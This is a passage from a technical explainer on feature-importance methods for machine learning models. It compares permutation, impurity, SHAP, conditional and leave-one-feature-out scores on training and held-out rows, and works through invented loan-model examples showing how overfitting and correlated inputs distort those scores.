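In a more extreme case, LMU Munich's lecture slides *Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)* fit boosted trees to 50 rows with 20 features and an outcome, all drawn independently at random. On training rows, permutation importance is above zero for several features that the model used to fit the noise. On test rows, it is about zero for all 20. According to the slides, shuffling a feature can raise the error only if it breaks a dependence in the data being scored. The accidental patterns in the 50 training rows do not recur in new ones.

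### Scoring the splits on other rows

Breiman and his co-authors mentioned the bias toward many-valued features in their 1984 book on decision trees, and experiments by Carolin Strobl and colleagues made it widely known in 2007. Breiman's permutation importance largely avoids the in-sample part of the problem because it scores each tree on its out-of-bag rows, the third or so that the tree's random training sample leaves out. Around 2019, several researchers applied the same idea to impurity importance.

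Zhou and Hooker (2020), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, keep the tree as it is but change how they measure impurity. When the outcome is a category, they define impurity as the chance that a training row and a held-out row from the same group have different outcomes. Suppose a split on the random number perfectly separates repayers from defaulters in the group of four borrowers. Held-out borrowers on each side of the threshold are still half repayers and half defaulters, so a training row and a held-out row have different outcomes half the time, as they did before the split. The drop in impurity is therefore zero, whereas ordinary impurity importance would record 0.5.

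Numerical outcomes need another adjustment. If repayment counts as 1 and default as 0, the lucky split lowers the squared error on the training rows from 0.25 to 0. But it raises the error on held-out rows from 0.25 to 0.5, because the tree predicts 0 or 1 for borrowers who are equally likely to repay or default. The held-out improvement alone would give the feature a score of −0.25, which over-corrects. Zhou and Hooker therefore add the training improvement of +0.25 and get zero. They prove that both versions average zero for a feature that is independent of the outcome in every region the tree might create.

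They tested the method on 1,000 simulated rows with ten features, of which only one, a two-valued feature, carried a weak signal. With trees ten levels deep, ordinary impurity importance ranked that feature last in all 100 repetitions, while the corrected score gave it an average rank between 1.5 and 1.7. In census data on incomes, the ordinary score ranked an added random column third and also placed a survey weight, the number of people each respondent stands for, in the top three. The corrected score ranked the survey weight at the bottom.

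The out-of-bag score that Li and colleagues proposed in June 2019 starts from a new way of writing impurity importance. As a row descends a tree, each split moves its predicted value up or down. Let $f_k(x_i)$ be the total movement of row $i$ due to splits on feature $k$. Then the importance of the feature in that tree is

$$\text{MDI}(k) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_k(x_i)\, y_i,$$

which is the covariance between those movements and the outcomes, because the movements add up to zero over the tree's training rows. The formula makes the fault easy to see: the tree builds $f_k$ to match the outcomes of certain rows, and the score then checks the match on the same rows. Li and colleagues compute the sum on out-of-bag rows instead. Zhou and Hooker object that this only reduces the bias, while their own score removes it for noise features.

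Loecher independently reached a similar solution in *Unbiased Variable Importance for Random Forests* (2020). He trained a forest to predict Titanic survival from age, sex, class and passenger ID number, and impurity importance ranked the ID third, even after he had shuffled the IDs. His method recomputes impurity on out-of-bag rows and adds a penalty when they disagree with the training rows. Without the penalty, a group in which 90% of the out-of-bag passengers survived would count as nearly pure even if only 20% of its training passengers had. Averaging hundreds of overfitted trees usually gives good predictions, but Loecher points out that it does not protect the importances from overfitting.

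### SHAP has a similar bias

Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, found that SHAP has the same problem, even though it does not add up impurity drops. The average absolute SHAP value of the passenger ID was well above zero, and it stayed above zero even when he averaged over out-of-bag rows only. The ID's score disappeared once he multiplied each out-of-bag SHAP value by the passenger's actual outcome before averaging.

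He also measured how well different scores separate real features from noise. The simulated data had 1,000 rows and 50 features, with two distinct values for the first feature, three for the second and so on up to 51. Five of the first ten features affected the outcome. He compared the scores by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real feature outscores a randomly chosen noise feature, which is 0.5 for guessing. Ordinary impurity importance had an AUC of 0.10, far worse than guessing, because most of the noise features had more values than the real ones. SHAP reached 0.66 overall, 0.56 on the rows that each tree had trained on and 0.73 on out-of-bag rows. Permutation importance reached 0.65. A version of Zhou and Hooker's score with an added correction for small groups did best, at 0.92.

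*Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) generalises impurity importance and finds in simulations that scoring each row with a fit that excludes it removes the advantage of many-valued features. *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* changes how the tree is built, using a statistical test to select a feature before choosing a threshold. According to *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026), the bias also affects tree-based models other than random forests.

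Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues published a comparison for SHAP, *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, in October 2026. Their own method estimates how far a SHAP value could move if the training data had included a few more cases with unknown outcomes. If 20 of the 60 rows in a leaf are positive, the leaf predicts 33%, and two extra rows would keep the prediction between 32% and 35%. A leaf with one positive row out of two predicts 50%, and two extra rows could move it anywhere from 25% to 75%. Noise features with many values tend to produce small leaves, so their SHAP values get wide intervals. A "pessimistic" score averages the smallest absolute value in each interval, and a "safe" score averages the largest.

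The comparison repeats Loecher's design with 2,000 rows. It includes two corrections that Loecher published in 2024.

| Score | What it averages | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, uncorrected | Absolute SHAP values | 0.82 |
| Safe SHAP | Largest absolute value in each interval | 0.81 |
| Pessimistic SHAP | Smallest absolute value in each interval | 0.83 |
| Shrunk SHAP | In-sample values, shrunk where out-of-sample values disagree | 0.79 |
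| Out-of-bag SHAP | Smoothed values based on in-bag and out-of-bag rows | 0.85 |

Zhu and colleagues averaged over only five repetitions and give no margins of error, so the order of the five methods is uncertain. None of the four alternatives scores more than 0.03 above plain SHAP, and two score below it. The scores are higher than Loecher's 0.66, probably because the sample is twice as large and, if the forests followed the paper's usual protocol, every leaf held at least five rows, whereas Loecher allowed leaves with only one. Larger leaves may well help more than any of the corrections. Zhu and colleagues also caution that the pessimistic score measures stability, not whether an attribution carries over to new cases.

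### A model that memorises row numbers

A small invented model shows why fresh rows remove the credit from one score and not from another. Let the outcome be

$$Y = 2X_1 + \varepsilon,$$

where $X_1$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are independent and each has a variance of 1. The data file also has a row number, $R$, which has nothing to do with the outcome. The model has learned the coefficient 2 exactly, but it also memorises the training errors:

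$$f(x_1, R) = 2x_1 + e(R).$$

Here $e(R)$ is the noise (the residual from $2x_1$) in the training row whose number is nearest to $R$. The analyst set aside the held-out rows at random, so their numbers fall between those of the training rows.

For a training row, the nearest training row is the row itself, so the lookup returns exactly the noise in $Y$ and the squared error is 0. After the row numbers are shuffled, the lookup returns some other row's noise. The error is then the difference between two independent noise terms, each with variance 1, so its mean square is 2, and the training-set permutation importance of $R$ is 2.

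For a held-out row, the lookup returns the noise of a neighbouring training row, which is unrelated to the held-out row's own noise, and the mean squared error is 2. After $R$ is shuffled, the lookup returns the noise of a different training row, which is also unrelated, so the error is still 2 and the held-out importance of $R$ is 0.

| | Training rows | Held-out rows |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error before shuffling | 0 | 2 |
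| Mean squared error after shuffling $R$ | 2 | 2 |
| Permutation importance of $R$ | 2 | 0 |
| Permutation importance of $X_1$ | 8 | 8 |
| Mean squared change in the output when $R$ changes | 2 | 2 |

The last line is the mean squared causal contribution to the prediction. Giving a row somebody else's number replaces one memorised residual with another, which changes the output by a mean square of 2 whether or not the model trained on that row. The training score of 2 therefore reflects a real causal contribution to the output. The held-out score of 0 is also right, because that contribution doesn't help to predict $Y$. Changing a row's number has no effect on the real-world outcome.

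Average absolute SHAP values behave like the last line. With normally distributed noise, $R$ scores about 0.8 on either set of rows, because SHAP measures how far the model's output moves without comparing that output with the outcome. Multiplying each SHAP value by the outcome before averaging gives 1 on training rows and 0 on held-out rows. Loecher found this pattern for the passenger ID. He treats the ID's SHAP score as biased, which is right if the ranking is meant to show what predicts survival. But his forest did split on the ID, so the score was not a mistake as a description of the fitted function.

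Refitting the model without $R$ lowers the mean squared error on held-out rows from 2 to 1, so the leave-one-feature-out importance of $R$ is −1. Its permutation importance of zero means only that shuffling the row numbers would not increase the error further. A bank that took the zero to mean that $R$ is harmless would keep an input that doubles its error.

### Neither set of rows makes a score causal

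It might seem from this example that training rows are the right choice for anyone interested in the causes of a prediction. But the match between the training score and the output's movement depended on the error being zero. If $f$ is the prediction before the shuffle and $f'$ the prediction after it, the rise in squared error for a row is

$$(y - f')^2 - (y - f)^2 = (f' - f)^2 - 2(y - f)(f' - f).$$

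The first term on the right is the squared change in the output, which is the causal part. The second term depends on how that change relates to the model's existing error. The lookup model has zero error on its training rows, so the second term is zero and the score equals the causal part. On held-out rows, the second term averages 2 and cancels the causal part.

The second term also averages to zero when the analyst shuffles a feature of a least-squares formula on its training rows, so the loan model's score of 128 for phone years is the mean squared change in its predictions. For most other models, the score on training or held-out rows combines the two terms.

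With other losses, the match can fail even on training rows that the model fits perfectly. The Titanic example measures accuracy, which changes only when a passenger's predicted class flips. If shuffling a column lowered a survivor's predicted chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.6, accuracy would stay the same, and this large change in the output would add nothing to the column's importance score. Impurity importance is even less of a causal measure, because computing it never involves changing an input.

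On either set of rows, a non-zero permutation score still shows that the model uses the feature, and a score of zero still doesn't show the opposite. To measure the causal contribution itself, the analyst can average $(f' - f)^2$ and leave the outcomes out altogether. Training rows and held-out rows then serve only as examples of the applicants for whom the effect matters. (Correlated inputs cause separate errors, because a shuffle may create applicants who could not exist.)

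Scoring features on held-out rows doesn't bring the ranking any closer to real-world effects either. It discounts patterns that exist only in the training file, such as the link between a passenger's ID and survival. A proxy still scores well because its link with the outcome also holds in new data. Phone years predict repayment among new borrowers as well as among old ones, and a barometer that forecasts storms in one year's records will do so in the next year's.

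### The case for each choice

Most advice favours held-out rows for permutation importance. The usual reason, which Dankers gives in *PFI*, a textbook chapter on this choice, is that permutation importance is calculated from the model's errors, and errors on training rows are too optimistic. The LMU slides recommend test data for finding out which features help a model generalise. The bank needs to know this if it is deciding which fields to keep on its form.

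The argument for using training rows is that they show what the model has learned to use, including things it should not have learned. Dankers concludes that the choice depends on whether the analyst wants to know this or how much each feature helps on new data. An auditor who suspects that a model has memorised customer numbers could miss it in a held-out ranking, where the customer number scores zero even though it still changes the prediction for every new applicant. *Permutation Feature Importance*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, recommends computing permutation importance on unseen data and using measures that do not involve the error, such as SHAP, to find out what the model used. This fits the lookup model, in which SHAP gave the row number credit on both training and held-out rows.

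Researchers disagree more about which rows to use for SHAP. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) reserves a group of rows for computing SHAP values, on the grounds that training rows would inflate the scores of features the model has memorised. Loecher's figures of 0.56 for training rows and 0.73 for out-of-bag rows suggest that this helps. But when Zhu and colleagues computed plain SHAP on test rows in an experiment with five features, it still assigned importance to the uninformative ones.

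*OTCliM* (2024), which models turbulence in the air near the ground, computes its importance scores on training rows. One reason it gives is that predictions match the true values more closely there. This is a weak reason when a model overfits, because part of the closer match may be memorised noise. The lookup model, for example, matches its training outcomes perfectly. The paper's other reason is that the final model often trains on all the available data, which leaves no held-out rows to score. A random forest can be scored on its out-of-bag rows instead. For other models, the analyst can split the data several ways, fit a model to each training part and score it on the rest, but the scores then describe those models and not the final one.

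### Reading the gap between the two scores

Computing permutation importance on both training and held-out rows takes little computation and gives the analyst more information than either score alone. If a feature scores high on training rows and near zero on held-out rows, the model has used it to overfit. If it scores high on both, the model uses it in a way that improves predictions on held-out rows too. If it scores near zero on both, either the model ignores the feature or the feature affects the output without changing the error. Changing the feature's value directly and checking whether the output changes will distinguish these two cases.

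Importance scores can differ between training and held-out rows without changing the ranking of the features. Dankers trained boosted trees on four independent, normally distributed features with true weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. In a well-tuned model, the ratio of the error after shuffling a feature to the original error ranged from about 1 to 2.4 on test rows and from 1.1 to 4 on training rows. When he made the model overfit, the training ratios spread much further apart and the test ratios barely changed, but the order of the features was the same in both models and on both sets of rows. All four features had real effects and equally many distinct values, so the model could overfit to each of them equally easily. The ranking is more likely to change when a dataset mixes features that have few distinct values, such as yes-or-no answers, with features that have many, such as ID numbers and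 exact amounts.

The fix depends on whether the gap affects one feature or all of them. If it is concentrated in a column such as a customer number, the bank should drop that column and refit. If every score is inflated, the model is too flexible, and larger leaves or shallower trees will shrink the gap, as they did for the Titanic forest. The bank should also check how it chose the held-out rows. If they are the most recent loans rather than a random selection, a gap may mean that a feature that used to predict repayment no longer does.

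Small gaps and small scores can also arise by chance. Shuffling the outcomes, refitting the model and recomputing the scores shows how high each feature scores when there is nothing to learn. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction and the Limits of SHAP* (2026) does this for a model that predicts which tumour fragments will provoke an immune response. Its gene-name feature has 173 different values across only 199 fragments, so the model sees hardly more than one example of each. The paper repeats the shuffle five times and divides each feature's real share of the SHAP total by its average share after shuffling. A ratio near 1 means that the feature's share is no larger than it would be from noise. The LMU slides describe a more formal version for permutation importance, introduced by André Altmann and colleagues in 2010, which repeats the shuffle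 many times and calculates a p-value for each feature. With hundreds of features, some will pass such a test by chance, so the slides advise using a stricter threshold as the number of features grows.

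## Shuffling or removing one feature when inputs are correlated

The loan model's three inputs were unrelated, which kept its scores simple. Among real applicants, older people tend to earn more and to have had their phone numbers longer. When two inputs contain much of the same information, a model can use either or both and predict about equally well. Methods that rank unrelated inputs the same way can then disagree completely about a feature's importance.

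### Two models with nearly the same error

Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ each have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and only $X_1$ affects the outcome:

$$Y = 2X_1 + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ also has a variance of 1. Model A is $2x_1$ and model B is $x_1 + x_2$. Model A's only error is the noise, so its mean squared error is 1. Model B's error is $(X_1 - X_2) + \varepsilon$. The difference $X_1 - X_2$ has a variance of $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.95 = 0.1$, so model B's mean squared error is 1.1. With a hundred test rows, an analyst could easily fail to tell the two models apart.

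Whether the analyst gets A or B may depend on the penalty used in fitting. A penalty on the squared weights favours B, whose squared weights add up to 2, compared with 4 for A. A penalty on the absolute weights is 2 for both, so the analyst gets A, which fits better.

Here $X_1'$ and $X_2'$ are values of $X_1$ and $X_2$ taken from other rows. Shuffling $X_1$ in model A makes the error $2X_1 - 2X_1' + \varepsilon$, with a variance of $4 + 4 + 1 = 9$, so the permutation importance is 8. Shuffling $X_2$ doesn't change the error. In model B, shuffling $X_1$ makes the error $(2X_1 - X_2) - X_1' + \varepsilon$, with a variance of $1.2 + 1 + 1 = 3.2$, which is 2.1 more than before shuffling. Shuffling $X_2$ makes it $X_1 - X_2' + \varepsilon$, with a variance of 3, which is 1.9 more than before.

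**Conditional permutation importance** takes the new value only from rows that match on the other features. Given $X_2$, the value of $X_1$ is $0.95X_2 + e$, where $e$ has variance $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$. The shuffle replaces only $e$, with a fresh draw $e'$. In model B, the error becomes $2e - e' - 0.05X_2 + \varepsilon$, with variance 1.49, so $X_1$ scores 0.39. Shuffling $X_2$ in the same way leaves the error variance unchanged, so $X_2$ scores zero.

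Leave-one-feature-out importance gives $X_1$ a score of 0.39, because the best model without $X_1$, $1.9x_2$, has an error of 1.39, while the best model with both features, A, has an error of 1. $X_2$ scores zero because A is still the best model without it.

| | A: $X_1$ | A: $X_2$ | B: $X_1$ | B: $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 8 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0.78 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 |
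| Leave-one-feature-out importance, best refit | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Change in the output when the input rises by one | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last line is the causal contribution to the prediction. Raising $X_2$ by one raises model B's output by one, just as raising $X_1$ does, yet the conditional score of $X_2$ is zero. The conditional shuffle changes model B's predictions by a mean square of 0.195. But the part of $X_2$ that $X_1$ doesn't determine was only adding noise to them, so replacing it doesn't change the average error. A conditional score of zero is therefore no evidence that the model ignores an input.

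### Predictions where there are no data

Model B is a short formula that gives reasonable answers for unusual combinations of inputs, but a flexible model may not. Shuffling one of two correlated features pairs high values of one with low values of the other, so the model has to extrapolate to combinations unlike any in its training data. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

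They tested the effect on simulated data with ten features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Five features had a coefficient of 1, one had a coefficient of 0, and the other four had coefficients of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The first two features, both with a coefficient of 1, were either independent or correlated at 0.9. They fitted random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions to 2,000 rows and computed permutation importance on those same rows.

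With independent features, all three kinds of model ranked the features in the order of their coefficients. With the correlation at 0.9, the linear regressions kept that order, but the forests and the neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the three other features that also had a coefficient of 1, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. In a variant with different sample sizes, adding rows removed the pair's inflated importance when the correlation was weak, but some inflation remained even at 5,000 rows when it was strong.

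The linear regressions were easy to fit because the true function was linear and the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1. Under those conditions, least squares estimates the weight of a correlated feature to within about 0.02. With 200 rows and a noise standard deviation of 1, the typical error would be about 0.5, and the importance scores would be wrong even without extrapolation.

Hooker and Mentch used a simpler case to explain the forests' behaviour, in which two features are correlated at 0.9 and only $x_1$ affects the outcome. The 200 training rows, plotted on a square, lie along the diagonal from the corner where both features are low to the corner where both are high. Shuffling $x_2$ scatters the rows over the whole square, including the two corners where one feature is high and the other low, which contain almost no training rows.

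A tree still makes a prediction in those corners, because its leaves are rectangles that together fill the whole square. A leaf that covers the bottom right corner, where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, must extend far enough to include some training rows. It predicts a low outcome if it extends left along the bottom edge to rows with a low $x_1$, and a high outcome if it extends up the right-hand edge to rows with a high $x_1$.

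For a row at (0.9, 0.9), the forest predicts about 0.9. If the shuffle changes the row's $x_2$ to 0.1, and half the trees split on $x_1$ and the other half on $x_2$, the prediction falls to about 0.5. The outcome doesn't depend on $x_2$, but shuffling $x_2$ has moved the prediction by 0.4 and increased the error.

This explains why an irrelevant feature receives credit. In the ten-feature experiment, though, both correlated features mattered and both were overrated. Hooker and Mentch suggest that the two features together produce a strong signal, so the trees split on one or the other more often. The forest then follows their effect more closely near the ends of their range, where forests usually flatten it.

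Neural networks have a different problem. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on the two-feature data, the networks' predictions varied much more from network to network in the empty corners than along the diagonal. This variation also raises the error after a shuffle.

Using held-out rows doesn't solve this, because shuffling creates the same impossible combinations in them. Burk and colleagues simulated 5,000 rows in which the outcome was $2x_1 + x_3$ plus a little noise. Neither $x_2$ nor $x_4$ had any effect, but $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. For a random forest, permutation importance on held-out rows was 6.67 for $x_1$, 0.152 for $x_2$ and 0.00002 for $x_4$. The score of $x_2$ was only about 2% of $x_1$'s, but it still made $x_2$ look as if it had some effect. With boosted trees, $x_2$'s score was under 0.1% of $x_1$'s, so the size of the problem depends heavily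 on the type of model.

### True of the model and false of the data

The forest does respond to $x_2$ in the empty corners. If someone enters 0.9 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$, the forest returns about 0.5, and correcting the second entry to 0.9 raises the output. The permutation score of $x_2$ therefore describes the model correctly but not the data. The same is true of $X_2$ in model B, and of the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$ in the linear model by Ewald and colleagues. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) draws this distinction for Shapley values, which are the subject of a similar dispute.

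Hooker and Mentch call permutation scores misleading, and they are for a scientist who wants to know what the outcome depends on. For an auditor, whether they are misleading depends on what inputs the model will receive. If applicants fill in their forms honestly and the population doesn't change, the bank will hardly ever see a 20-year-old who has had the same phone number for 30 years. A score that depends heavily on such cases is a poor guide to the decisions the bank will make. But if applicants can lie about one field, the bank should worry about unusual combinations. Even then, the score may not hold for a retrained model, since retraining can change how the model behaves in regions without training data.

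### Measuring how far a shuffle goes

An analyst can check whether a permutation score relies on extrapolation before running a slower method. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test for random forests. The analyst adds a column of random numbers to the data, trains the forest, and then shuffles one column at a time. After each shuffle, the analyst measures the average distance between a shuffled row and the training rows that share its leaves. The random column gives the baseline, because shuffling a feature that is independent of all the others doesn't change the distribution of rows. If shuffling another feature produces larger distances than this, the forest is extrapolating. To obtain a p-value, the analyst repeatedly swaps the labels "feature" and "baseline" at random within each pair of distances and counts how often the difference is at least as extreme as the observed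 one.

In simulations with eight features and 500 rows, two features with a correlation of 0.75 had p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-values for the independent features were well above 0.5. The test also detected the strong dependence between the sine and cosine of a random angle, which a correlation table would miss because the two are uncorrelated. For a group of features correlated at 0.25, most p-values were not unusually small, and ordinary permutation importance was barely inflated.

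Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional permutation score as the true importance and count any excess over it as inflation. This overstates the damage, because at a correlation of 0.75, a linear model's conditional score for a feature is only 44% of its ordinary score even if the model is exactly right everywhere. In one of their designs, all eight features had the same coefficient, but six belonged to correlated groups and two were independent. Ordinary permutation ranked the two independent features last and conditional permutation ranked them first, so neither reflected the equal coefficients. The test shows only that the shuffled rows are far from the data, not whether the predictions there are bad.

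The test also needs a small number of features. In data with many columns, all rows are about equally far apart, and the p-values of dependent features rise until the test no longer detects those features. For a prostate cancer dataset, Foote and Krizanc first reduced 630 genes to seven combined components. The test then flagged three components as doubtful, and those had the largest gaps between the two kinds of permutation score. However, the resulting ranking is of components, so a biologist who wants to know about one gene has to work back from them.

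### Restricting the shuffle

The simplest way to keep shuffled rows realistic is to group them into bins by the features correlated with the one being shuffled, then shuffle only within each bin. The bank could shuffle phone years among applicants of similar age and income. With many correlated features, the bins must be wide to hold enough rows, and shuffling within wide bins can produce unrealistic combinations again. Other methods model the feature's distribution given the other features and draw new values from it.

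Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, combine this idea with one from Fisher and colleagues, who suggested predicting a feature from the others and shuffling only the prediction errors. On its own, that method can produce values outside the feature's range, such as a negative age. The new procedure first uses each value's rank to convert it to a position on a bell curve, with the median at 0. It then shuffles the prediction errors on that scale and converts the results back to the original units. If the dependence among the features follows a Gaussian copula, meaning that they are jointly normal after the conversion, the new rows provably have the same distribution as the real ones.

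The effect can be very large. Using data on house values in 506 areas of Boston, Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features, which explained 92% of the variance in test data. Ordinary permutation ranked the share of land zoned for large plots first, with a score of about 220. House values have a variance of 84, so the shuffled rows must have produced very inaccurate predictions. With the restricted shuffle, the score fell to 0.72, and access to motorways and the property tax rate ranked highest. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected. Forests average outcomes in the training data, so their predictions stay within the range of those outcomes, whereas a product of two features can grow without limit.

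A second restricted method in the same paper, which takes the new values from knockoffs (the synthetic stand-ins for features), gave the zoning feature a score of 54. The two methods should agree when the Gaussian copula assumption holds, so the gap between 0.72 and 54 suggests that at least one of them does not work as intended on these data.

Borgonovo and colleagues also repeated the ten-feature experiment, but defined true importance as the rise in the true function's error under restricted shuffles. By this standard, the score of each of the two correlated features drops from 0.1667 to 0.0332 when their correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. Both have a coefficient of 1, yet they then rank below a feature with a coefficient of 0.5, which scores 0.0438. Hooker and Mentch judged the same models against the order of the coefficients, so the two papers would disagree about which models rank the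 features correctly.

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* objects to conditional scores for this reason. Take a linear model that matches the true function, with features of variance 1 of which two have a correlation of $\rho$. Conditional shuffling shrinks the permutation score of either correlated feature from the usual $2\beta_j^2$, where $\beta_j$ is the feature's weight, to

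$$2\beta_j^2(1 - \rho^2).$$

At a correlation of 0.95, the conditional score is about a tenth of the ordinary score, and it goes to zero as the correlation approaches 1. Suppose two features with a correlation of 0.95 each have a weight of 1, and a third feature, unrelated to them, has a weight of 0.5. The conditional scores are about 0.2 for each of the first two and 0.5 for the third, although changing the third input moves the output half as far as the same change in either of the others.

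The paper's alternative divides a feature's range into short intervals and, for each row, moves the feature from one end of its interval to the other while holding the other inputs fixed. It then adds up the changes in the output along paths through neighbouring rows and takes the variance of the totals as the score. Because every step starts near a real row, the method needs little extrapolation. In a linear model, the score is the squared weight times the feature's variance, regardless of how the inputs are correlated. The scores are therefore 4 and 0 for the two inputs of model A, and 1 and 1 for those of model B.

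This method is the better choice for learning how the model responds to changes in its inputs under ordinary conditions. It can't show what the model does in the empty corners, since none of its steps go there. Borgonovo and colleagues built two scores from the same kind of local steps, and the values of one depended on how finely they divided the range. The other ranked the correlated pair level with the other features that had a coefficient of 1, in line with the objection to conditional scores.

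### Refitting without the feature

Leave-one-feature-out importance avoids extrapolation, because each model makes predictions only for real rows. But it understates the importance of redundant features, including ones that are not near-duplicates like those in the simulations by Raskutti and colleagues. In an example based on one in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, $X_1$ is the square of $X_2$ and the outcome depends only on $X_1$. Removing $X_1$ doesn't make a flexible model less accurate, because the model can square $X_2$ instead. Removing $X_2$ doesn't either, because $X_1$ determines everything predictable about the outcome. Both features therefore score zero.

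These zeros correctly show that the bank could stop collecting any one of the fields, but not that it could stop collecting several together. In the two-model example, dropping $X_1$ raises the error by 0.39 and dropping $X_2$ doesn't raise it at all, but dropping both raises it by 4, from 1 to 5. A bank that deletes every low-scoring field at once could therefore lose most of its model's accuracy. It should delete one, refit the model, and compute the scores again.

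According to Hooker and Mentch, the most reliable check they know of for this problem is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then refit the model. With 50 features there are 1,225 pairs, so in practice an analyst would check only pairs or groups that are clearly correlated. The software by Burk and colleagues accepts user-defined groups.

Small scores can also mislead. In the forest example by Burk and colleagues, leaving out the correlated but irrelevant $x_2$ gave a score of 0.002, and leaving out the independent noise feature $x_4$ gave 0.004, compared with 0.75 for $x_1$. Both small scores were statistically significant, with p-values below one in ten million, although neither feature affects the outcome. A likely reason is that removing any column also changes how many features the forest considers at each split, so the forests trained with and without the column differ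 in more than that feature.

Shuffling the column and then refitting gets around this, since the number of columns stays the same and the new model learns not to use the shuffled column. Hooker and Mentch tried it on hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high by the forest's ordinary permutation importance but low after refitting. The data also include how warm it felt, which can probably substitute for the temperature. The low rank means that the forest can predict rentals without the measured temperature, but cyclists may still care how warm it is.

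### Sharing the credit and changing the training

Researchers may have several measurements of the same underlying process and want to know which of them carry the signal, even if any one would be enough. *Disentangled Feature Importance* proposes a score for this purpose. It converts the correlated features into the same number of independent ones, keeping them as close as possible to the originals. It then scores the independent features and distributes those scores among the original features according to how strongly each original feature varies with each independent one.

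In the two-model example, the independent features score about 2.6 and 1.4. Passing these scores back gives 2.2 for $X_1$ and 1.8 for $X_2$, which add up to 4, the variance of $2X_1$. The paper's own simulation has $Y = 5X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ is correlated with $X_1$ at 0.8. The formula gives 17 for $X_1$ and 8 for $X_2$, whereas leaving out $X_1$ would reduce the explained variance by 9 and leaving out $X_2$ would not reduce it at all.

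The score of 1.8 for $X_2$ is the same whether the analyst has fitted model A or model B, because the method describes the ideal prediction function for the population. The score therefore can't show that a particular model uses $X_2$, and model A doesn't use it. It also doesn't show that $X_2$ is needed, and the paper warns against reading a high score as a reason to keep a feature in a minimal set. The score also depends on the chosen conversion, and the paper treats different conversions as defining different quantities.

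Correlation can also distort training itself, which all the methods so far take as given. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (Fröhlich, Durst and Behr, 2025) gives an example in which the outcome is $X_1 + X_2$ plus noise, and three more features have no effect. The two real features have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and every other pair has a correlation of 0.8. In random forests trained on 1,000 rows, the three irrelevant features had the highest impurity importance, on average over 1,000 repetitions.

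Each irrelevant feature is closely related to both real ones, so its correlation with their sum is $1.6/\sqrt{3} = 0.92$. A real feature's correlation with the same sum is only $1.5/\sqrt{3} = 0.87$. An irrelevant feature is therefore the better predictor on its own, and a tree that picks one feature at a time tends to start with it. If all the correlations are 0.8, the real features correlate more strongly with the sum (0.95 against 0.84), and the forests rank them first.

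Here the forests do rely on the wrong features, as the ranking indicates, so Fröhlich and colleagues change how the trees grow. When a tree considers splitting on a feature, their method gives more weight to rows with unusual combinations of values for that feature and the others, so that the feature is no longer correlated with the rest in the weighted data. They borrow the weights from causal inference, where researchers use them to make treated and untreated patients comparable. A setting limits how unequal the weights can become, because a few heavily weighted rows would make the splits unreliable.

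The measure of success was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every real feature ranks above every irrelevant one. In a test with 100 features, including a group with a similar pattern of correlations, 5,000 rows and little noise, weighting raised this figure from 0.42 to 0.66 for continuous features and from 0.42 to nearly 1 for features with three values. With 500 rows and three-valued features, weighting made no difference. Accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changed, but with continuous features and the larger sample, the share of variance explained on data with the correlations removed rose from 0.45 to 0.67. The method produces a different forest, so an auditor can't apply it to an existing model.

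### Picking a score for the claim

| Method | Scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ with model B | Claim it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2.1 and 1.9 | The model uses the input, counting combinations that never occur |
| Conditional or restricted permutation | 0.39 and 0 | The input improves this model's accuracy beyond what the others provide |
| Leave-one-feature-out | 0.39 and 0 | Models of this kind predict worse without the feature |
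| Accumulated local effects | 1 and 1 | Changing the input changes the output for realistic cases |
| Disentangled importance | 2.2 and 1.8 | The feature carries predictive signal, whether or not others carry it too |

The table leaves out TRIP because TRIP is used to check whether a permutation score can be trusted, not to compute one. Analysts can use local sample weighting to support the claim that a feature is part of the function that generated the data, but they have to train a new model to do so.

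A high permutation score together with a conditional score near zero usually means that the model relies on a feature it could do without, or that shuffling has created combinations of values that don't occur in the data. TRIP can help distinguish these explanations in a forest. If the first is right, the analyst can shuffle the correlated features together, so that each row receives both values from the same other row. This raises the error by 8 in model A and by 7.8 in model B, so the models depend on the pair almost equally, even though they differ considerably in how much they rely on $X_1$ and $X_2$ individually.

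## Reading Shapley values when inputs are correlated

A Shapley value is calculated from the model's expected predictions when only some of an applicant's features are known. The loan formula needs numbers for income, debt and phone years, so anyone who computes a Shapley value has to decide how to fill in the unknown features. The two common rules for doing this agree when the inputs are independent, but they can rank the same model's features differently when the inputs are correlated.

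### Two ways to fill in a form

Suppose the only known fact about an applicant is that she has had her phone number for two years. The first rule takes every applicant in the file, overwrites the phone field with a two, leaves the other fields alone and averages the model's predictions. This is the **marginal value function**, which researchers also call interventional:

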